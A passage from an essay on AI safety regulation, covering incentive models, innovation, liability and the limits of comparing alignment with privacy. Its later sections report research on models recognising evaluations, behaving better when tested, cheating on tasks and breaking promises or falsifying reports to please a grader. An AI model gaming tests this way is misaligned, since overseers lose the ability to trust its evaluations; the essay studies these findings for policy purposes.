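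In their simplest game, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, and the two firms agree how to share revenue. The developer then raises the model's safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁. Their profits are:

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

- r is the revenue from each unit of final safety.
- δ is the developer's share of the revenue.
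- c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. Squaring the amount of work makes each extra unit of safety cost more than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms share revenue equally, the results are:

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
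| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.25. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist must do all the work or earn nothing. The specialist does the work because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer gives up 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and the product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule.

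In this example, setting minimum safety levels for both firms doubles safety and leaves both better off. A promise between them would not achieve this. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.313 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by continuing to 1. If the specialist stopped at 0.75, the developer's profit would fall to 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement, so the developer would not take the risk. The rule lets each firm rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

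They prove that, in this version of the game, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire. A rule that requires at least the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire. Safety falls by only 2 per cent in the example, so the result gives more reason to avoid weak rules than to fear large harm from them.

The game also assumes that everyone can measure safety as a single number, that penalties always work and that customers pay for safety. Some rules still backfired in a second version, where customers pay for performance too. But if customers paid nothing for a particular kind of safety, firms would already provide little of it, and a weak rule could hardly reduce it further. The game also leaves out invention, because both firms already know how to buy safety and what it costs. We can therefore use it to decide where to place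 a requirement, but not to predict whether the requirement would lead to new techniques.

### Does strict regulation suppress innovation?

Abiri argues that governments need not choose between safety and innovation. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", and firms that took part raised 15 per cent more funding. American drug regulation became faster without ending safety review. The median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law on user fees to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Abiri accepts that bad rules are costly and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

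These examples make a good case for well-staffed regulators and predictable procedures. They are weaker evidence that strict rules impose little burden. A sandbox helps firms comply with existing rules, and the drug figures compare a slow review with a faster one, not with no review. The argument is also in tension with the hope that rules will force invention, because developers who can easily meet a rule with existing methods have little reason to look for new ones.

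Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) worry in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that strict rules stop the experiments that would solve the problem. In the 1950s researchers were exploring dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules came to favour the same types. Light water reactors became dominant worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Researchers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors.

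Bryan and Teodoridis think limiting the size of AI models could do similar damage, because they see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. Regulators also struggle to predict which risks will matter. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, published in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models.

The reactor case is a strong argument against rules that favour existing designs, but a weaker one against rules that set a demanding result and let developers choose how to reach it. Bryan and Teodoridis themselves recommend regulating goals instead of methods. Their claim about larger models also looks less convincing than it did in 2024, because more capable models have since become good at recognising tests, which makes it harder to tell whether they are aligned.

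### Would the market do it anyway?

If customers already want aligned models, a rule may add little. The strongest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make language models follow instructions. People compare two answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices:

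P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017. To teach goals that are hard to write down, they had people train a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing between short video clips. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year. Researchers interested in safety helped to invent the method, but no law required it, and it spread through the industry mostly because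 of commercial demand for more useful products.

Bryan and Teodoridis expect more of this, since companies competing to sell coding assistants have to make them controllable. Customers soon notice if an assistant ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files, and they can switch to a rival. They are much less likely to notice if it hides its mistakes well or behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

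Users may prefer a badly aligned model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

Customers also have little reason to pay for protecting other people. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer mortgage questions gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg found the same weakness in markets for personal data.

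Companies may still compete on safety for other reasons, such as recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies usually then became much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this "a cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The tactic also works only for practices that outsiders can see.

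Seat belts are a useful comparison because the market led one company to invent and sell the three-point belt but did not get everyone to use it. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and built a successful brand on safety. American law did not require belts in new cars until 1968, and wearing a three-point belt took decades to become normal.

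A safety rule is therefore most likely to create new demand for research on concealment, behaviour under testing and harm to third parties. It would add little demand for research on better instruction-following, which developers would work on anyway.

### Liability and rewards

Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability to bans in most cases. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it by whatever method works best, and the regulator doesn't have to predict which one. They would restrict developers in advance only when a specific harm is foreseeable and preventable.

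Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Courts may also be unable to trace a harm to a particular model. And if the law requires only reasonable care, a developer may avoid liability by doing what its competitors do, which gives it little reason to invent something better. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and thinks neither is enough alone.

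Arbel proposes rewards instead of penalties, partly because they face less political opposition. His main model is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered tax credits for research on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. Drug companies already had plenty of money, so the credit worked by changing how they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies also have the money but lack the incentive to spend it on safety. He would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10 per cent, for using models with a safety certificate, favour safe developers in government purchasing, and award a presidential medal for safety research.

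It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company could present ordinary progress as safety work. He thinks the subsidies would be too modest to be worth diverting. But without diverting anything, a company could claim the subsidy for reliability research it was already doing, and the public would pay for work that customers had also paid for. Arbel's audits would have to prevent such claims.

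*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives some support for rewarding careful developers. In its model, two developers race for a large prize, and skipping precautions makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster in which it loses everything. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two are better off overall taking them when the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent, but competition favours skipping them until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. Penalties can help between those two levels of risk. Below 33 per cent, penalties mainly slow useful work, whereas rewards for careful developers do not. The model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, and counting harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for penalties.

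### Private regulators and open research models

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking models, which would create demand for the kind of testing that is missing. But their income would come from the companies they regulated, so a lenient regulator might attract more business. The government would have to catch lenient regulators by measuring results, which is feasible for car accidents but very hard for a catastrophe that has never happened.

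Other proposals would make research easier rather than more profitable. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, call for a law requiring each frontier developer to release a small "analog" of its model. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters, learn from the same data, and come out within three months of the original. Outside researchers could then study it freely.

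Their case depends on whether findings from small models apply to large ones. Researchers found a direction in the internal activity of a 0.5-billion-parameter model that switched off a hidden harmful behaviour. They translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the behaviour from nearly 100 per cent of trials to under 5 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the larger models were only three to six times the size of the small one. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog, and might have learned kinds of concealment that the analog had not.

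Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. That looks too low. By a rough calculation, the computing time they allow would cover fewer than 200 billion tokens, while frontier developers train on trillions. Training on ten trillion tokens would cost about $4 million at the same price, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

Public funding would help with the same problem. Bryan and Teodoridis think universities may be better places for safety research and other basic work that companies cannot easily profit from. In the choice model, public money and open models lower the cost of a compliant technique and raise the chance of finding one. Houdry's early work did the same for the catalytic converter. But neither public money nor open models require companies to use what researchers find.

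### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law that would come closer to the kind of requirement the argument depends on. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks, including alignment risks, whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one's capabilities.

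As worded, the waiting period would let a company use its new model for safety research, so the company might shift effort toward that work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputed decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. The EPA faced similar disputes with carmakers, but it could measure emissions with an exhaust test.

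David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors. In October, Sacks had objected in more detail to an earlier bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill counts models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

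The concern is reasonable, since small firms bore most of the GDPR's costs. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, so it might find the law easier to follow than a rival would. But we would not expect a company seeking protection to take Amodei's other positions. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the federal law. Laufer and colleagues' game also shows that firms can benefit from a rule that makes products safer, so we cannot judge the law by Anthropic's interest in it. Legislators could meet much of Sacks's October objection by raising the threshold as frontier models grow.

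## Limits of the comparison with privacy

A law that kept unsafe models off the market would improve safety only if researchers could develop adequate techniques in time, and if a model that met the law's requirements was safer. These are the fourth and fifth premises of the argument. Privacy is a poor guide to both because alignment researchers have not found a precise definition of what they want, as privacy researchers eventually did.

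### What alignment has instead of a definition

A proof that a procedure satisfies differential privacy holds no matter what an attacker knows. Researchers can prove this because people write the procedure and decide how much noise it adds. In contrast, nobody writes the steps a language model follows to choose its words, and nobody has a mathematical definition of what it means for a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

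Most evidence about alignment comes from behavioural tests, in which a tester gives the model chances to misbehave and counts how often it does. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a limit on what these counts can establish. Suppose one model always refuses to forge an invoice, and another refuses only when something in the prompt suggests a test. If every test prompt contains such a hint, the two models get the same score no matter how many prompts are tried. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

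The proof assumes that a model can detect a test and act on what it detects, so it does not show how often real models do so. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that tests can find failures and put limits on a model's behaviour in the conditions they cover.

Privacy researchers solved a similar problem by constraining the procedure instead of testing its outputs. The closest equivalent for a neural network is formal verification, which has produced proofs about small networks for aircraft collision avoidance but does not yet scale to language models. Verification also requires a precise property to prove, and "never deceives the user" is much harder to define precisely than "never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far above".

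A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, but its conclusion is no stronger than that evidence. A case for a bridge can cite the measured strength of its steel, while a case that a frontier model is aligned has to rely on behavioural tests or interpretability findings, so it shares their weaknesses. A developer can argue instead that monitoring and isolation would stop even a misaligned model from doing harm. That claim is easier to check, because staff can try to break the containment.

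Supporters of safety rules can reply that privacy also lacked a precise definition for a long time. Congress passed Title 13 in 1954, and Dwork and colleagues published their definition 52 years later. In the meantime, the Census Bureau published less detailed tables, withheld figures and swapped household records, which surely protected people better than doing nothing. The 1970 exhaust limits did not depend on a theory of clean air either. A safety law could start with what developers can already measure, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard against weapons advice.

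This reply is convincing for safeguards against misuse but weaker for alignment. The bureau could check how well swapping had worked by comparing its reconstructed records with the confidential originals, but nobody has a true record of a model's aims to compare with its test results.

### When a score becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. A safety score could break down in the same way. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real tasks, and a law requires a rate below 3 per cent in tests. The developer tries two kinds of extra training:

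| Version | Misbehaves in tests | Misbehaves in real use | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% | No |
| Behaves better everywhere | 5% | 5% | No |
| Recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those | 2% | 10% | Yes |

The law would block the safest version and allow one that is no safer than the original. This could happen without any intent to deceive if the developer simply keeps whichever version scores best.

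In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the gap by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. AI developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests and in everyday use, but they cannot make this comparison for disasters that have never happened.

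### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. They asked 12 models whether each transcript came from a test, then calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

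A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. For its Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic therefore used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model privately treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. It found such signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The forum user cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card barely estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse.

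*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give its opinion on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The evidence on this conflicts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

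*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, gives weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode where it suspected a test, the model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse to pour a liquid, decided that the correct response was probably to pour it, and did so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

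In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what people usually fear. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its score substantially, in opposite directions.

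This may explain peralice's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. It could also be a problem for regulators. The purpose of a test required by law would probably be public, so models could learn it from their training data and developers could train for it.

Some tests remain useful even when a model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a task would make a model equally suspicious in real use, the model's behaviour in the test is still representative. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in deployment. Both points apply better to situations that models already meet than to the rare situations in which a model could do the most damage.

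### Learning to please the grader

Training may teach a model to aim at passing tests. Reinforcement learning usually relies on an automated grader to score the model's attempts. A model can learn to do what its developers intended, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which of the two the model has learned by watching what it does.

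Researchers at OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader and then checked whether its behaviour changed too:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty.
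2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what each party wanted and never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

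The tested versions came from early and late in one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, and that run included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

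The late version kept its promise mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The results were similar on a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, with documents that put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training. The results changed little when the documents put two of the other parties in conflict, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

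These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain in some of them. Training on artificial documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues could not state the grader's preferences in the prompt instead, because capable models can recognise that as a test too.

This is the most direct evidence against the fifth premise. If a law made passing a test more valuable, developers would have more reason to train models on similar tests, and some models might learn to satisfy graders instead of becoming safer. Such a model could pass the legal test and still misbehave when nobody was checking. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and forbidding developers to train on them, but Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model could apply the same strategy to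 a test it had never seen.

### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability could help because it does not depend only on a model's visible behaviour. It has worked when researchers knew the answer in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic ran an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 on another model. Suppressing one signal of test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, according to a system card quoted in a forum thread under Ivanov's name. Suppressing the other signals Anthropic tried had much smaller effects.

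Heidari and colleagues examined how closely such signals match what a model writes. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. In all six open-weight models they studied, the probe distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance at some layer. Pushing the activations towards "test" in four of these models generally made them mention tests more often.

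But the probe was almost useless for predicting when a model would mention a test on its own. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. Heidari and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to treat what a model represents, what it writes and how it responds to such interventions as separate. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly suggests that test awareness may be several loosely related phenomena.

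Researchers can show that a signal exists inside a model and that changing it affects behaviour, but they cannot yet show that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave, because a probe detects only the pattern they built it to find. A developer could also satisfy a regulator with a plausible but misleading account of how a model works, as a lender can when explaining a refusal to an applicant. If a law capped a probe's reading, developers might train the model until the reading fell below the cap, and the probe could then stop tracking what it once measured.

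### Fourteen years and 3.6 months

The Census Bureau first used differential privacy for a national census in 2020, 14 years after Dwork and colleagues defined it. AI is advancing much faster than that. The evaluator METR measures this pace with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

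The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The fourteen-year comparison may be too pessimistic. The bureau had already used differential privacy for its commuting map in 2008, two years after it was defined, and a complete census is an unusually hard application. But even in two years, time horizons would double 6.7 times at the current rate, growing by a factor of about 100. If a model can now complete a 27-hour task, its successor could then complete one taking 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Researchers would need their techniques to work on that successor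 as well as on the model they started with.

AI also speeds up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined by how much, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Safety researchers can use the same models, so the pace of AI could support the fourth premise as well as threaten it.

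AI progress may not help safety research as much as it helps other work. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Designing good tests is a large part of alignment research. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

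Suppose AI makes programming four times as fast but does not speed up judgement. A year-long project with ten months of programming and two of judgement would then take 4.5 months, while one with six months of each would take 7.5. Much safety work, such as building classifiers and monitors, probably resembles the first project, while deciding whether a model's good behaviour is genuine resembles the second. Capabilities research requires judgement too, so nobody knows how large the difference is.

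### Harms that a fine cannot repair

Most privacy failures harm the people in one dataset. Nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis, but the company responsible usually survives and pays a fine, and others can learn from its mistake. The Census Bureau, for example, learned how weak swapping was by attacking tables it had already published. Learning this way would be reckless with a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because no fine could make up for the harm from the first failure. Requirements aimed at such harms therefore have to work before the model is released.

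Unlike most privacy techniques, safety techniques can also make a model more useful. Human feedback did this for language models while making them easier to control, whereas differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate. Developers need less persuasion to adopt techniques that improve a model, but these techniques can also help them build and sell more capable models, which then need better safeguards. Privacy techniques have a milder version of this problem, since federated learning and added noise let companies use data they would otherwise not have collected.

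National laws also protect people better from privacy violations than from dangerous models. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, but an EU safety law would do little to protect a European hospital from someone abroad who attacked it with a model trained and sold under looser rules. A strict law in a large market could still lead to techniques that developers elsewhere adopt, but it could not force them to.

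### The alignment problem of regulation

A rule sincerely meant to require safety can still fail because it does not fit its purpose. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Such rules may do little about the harm that motivated them, which the paper calls regulatory mismatch, or they may conflict with other things that society values. Differential privacy can create such a conflict, because stronger protection can make statistics about a minority less reliable.

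Their main example of mismatch is biological weapons. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers on creating a pandemic similar to those chatbots had given students in a widely reported study. If so, controlling laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might prevent more harm than restricting language models. The chatbots in that comparison were from 2023, and Anthropic has since released models for which it could not rule out substantial help with such weapons. The advice to compare a rule on AI with other ways of preventing the same harm still holds.

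Guha and colleagues also warn against rules that demand technology nobody has, such as reliable watermarks (hidden marks that identify text as AI-generated). By this standard, Congress should not have set the 1970 exhaust limits, which also required technology that did not yet exist, but the EPA could measure whether a car met them. Alignment lacks both a technique and an adequate measurement, so if a law required it, a regulator could not tell when a developer had succeeded.

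Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, recommends that governments first learn more about the risks. It favours reports of harmful incidents and government-supervised outside audits, which would let officials check companies' claims without a large new agency. It expresses more doubt about licensing, which could burden small developers and impede useful safety research.
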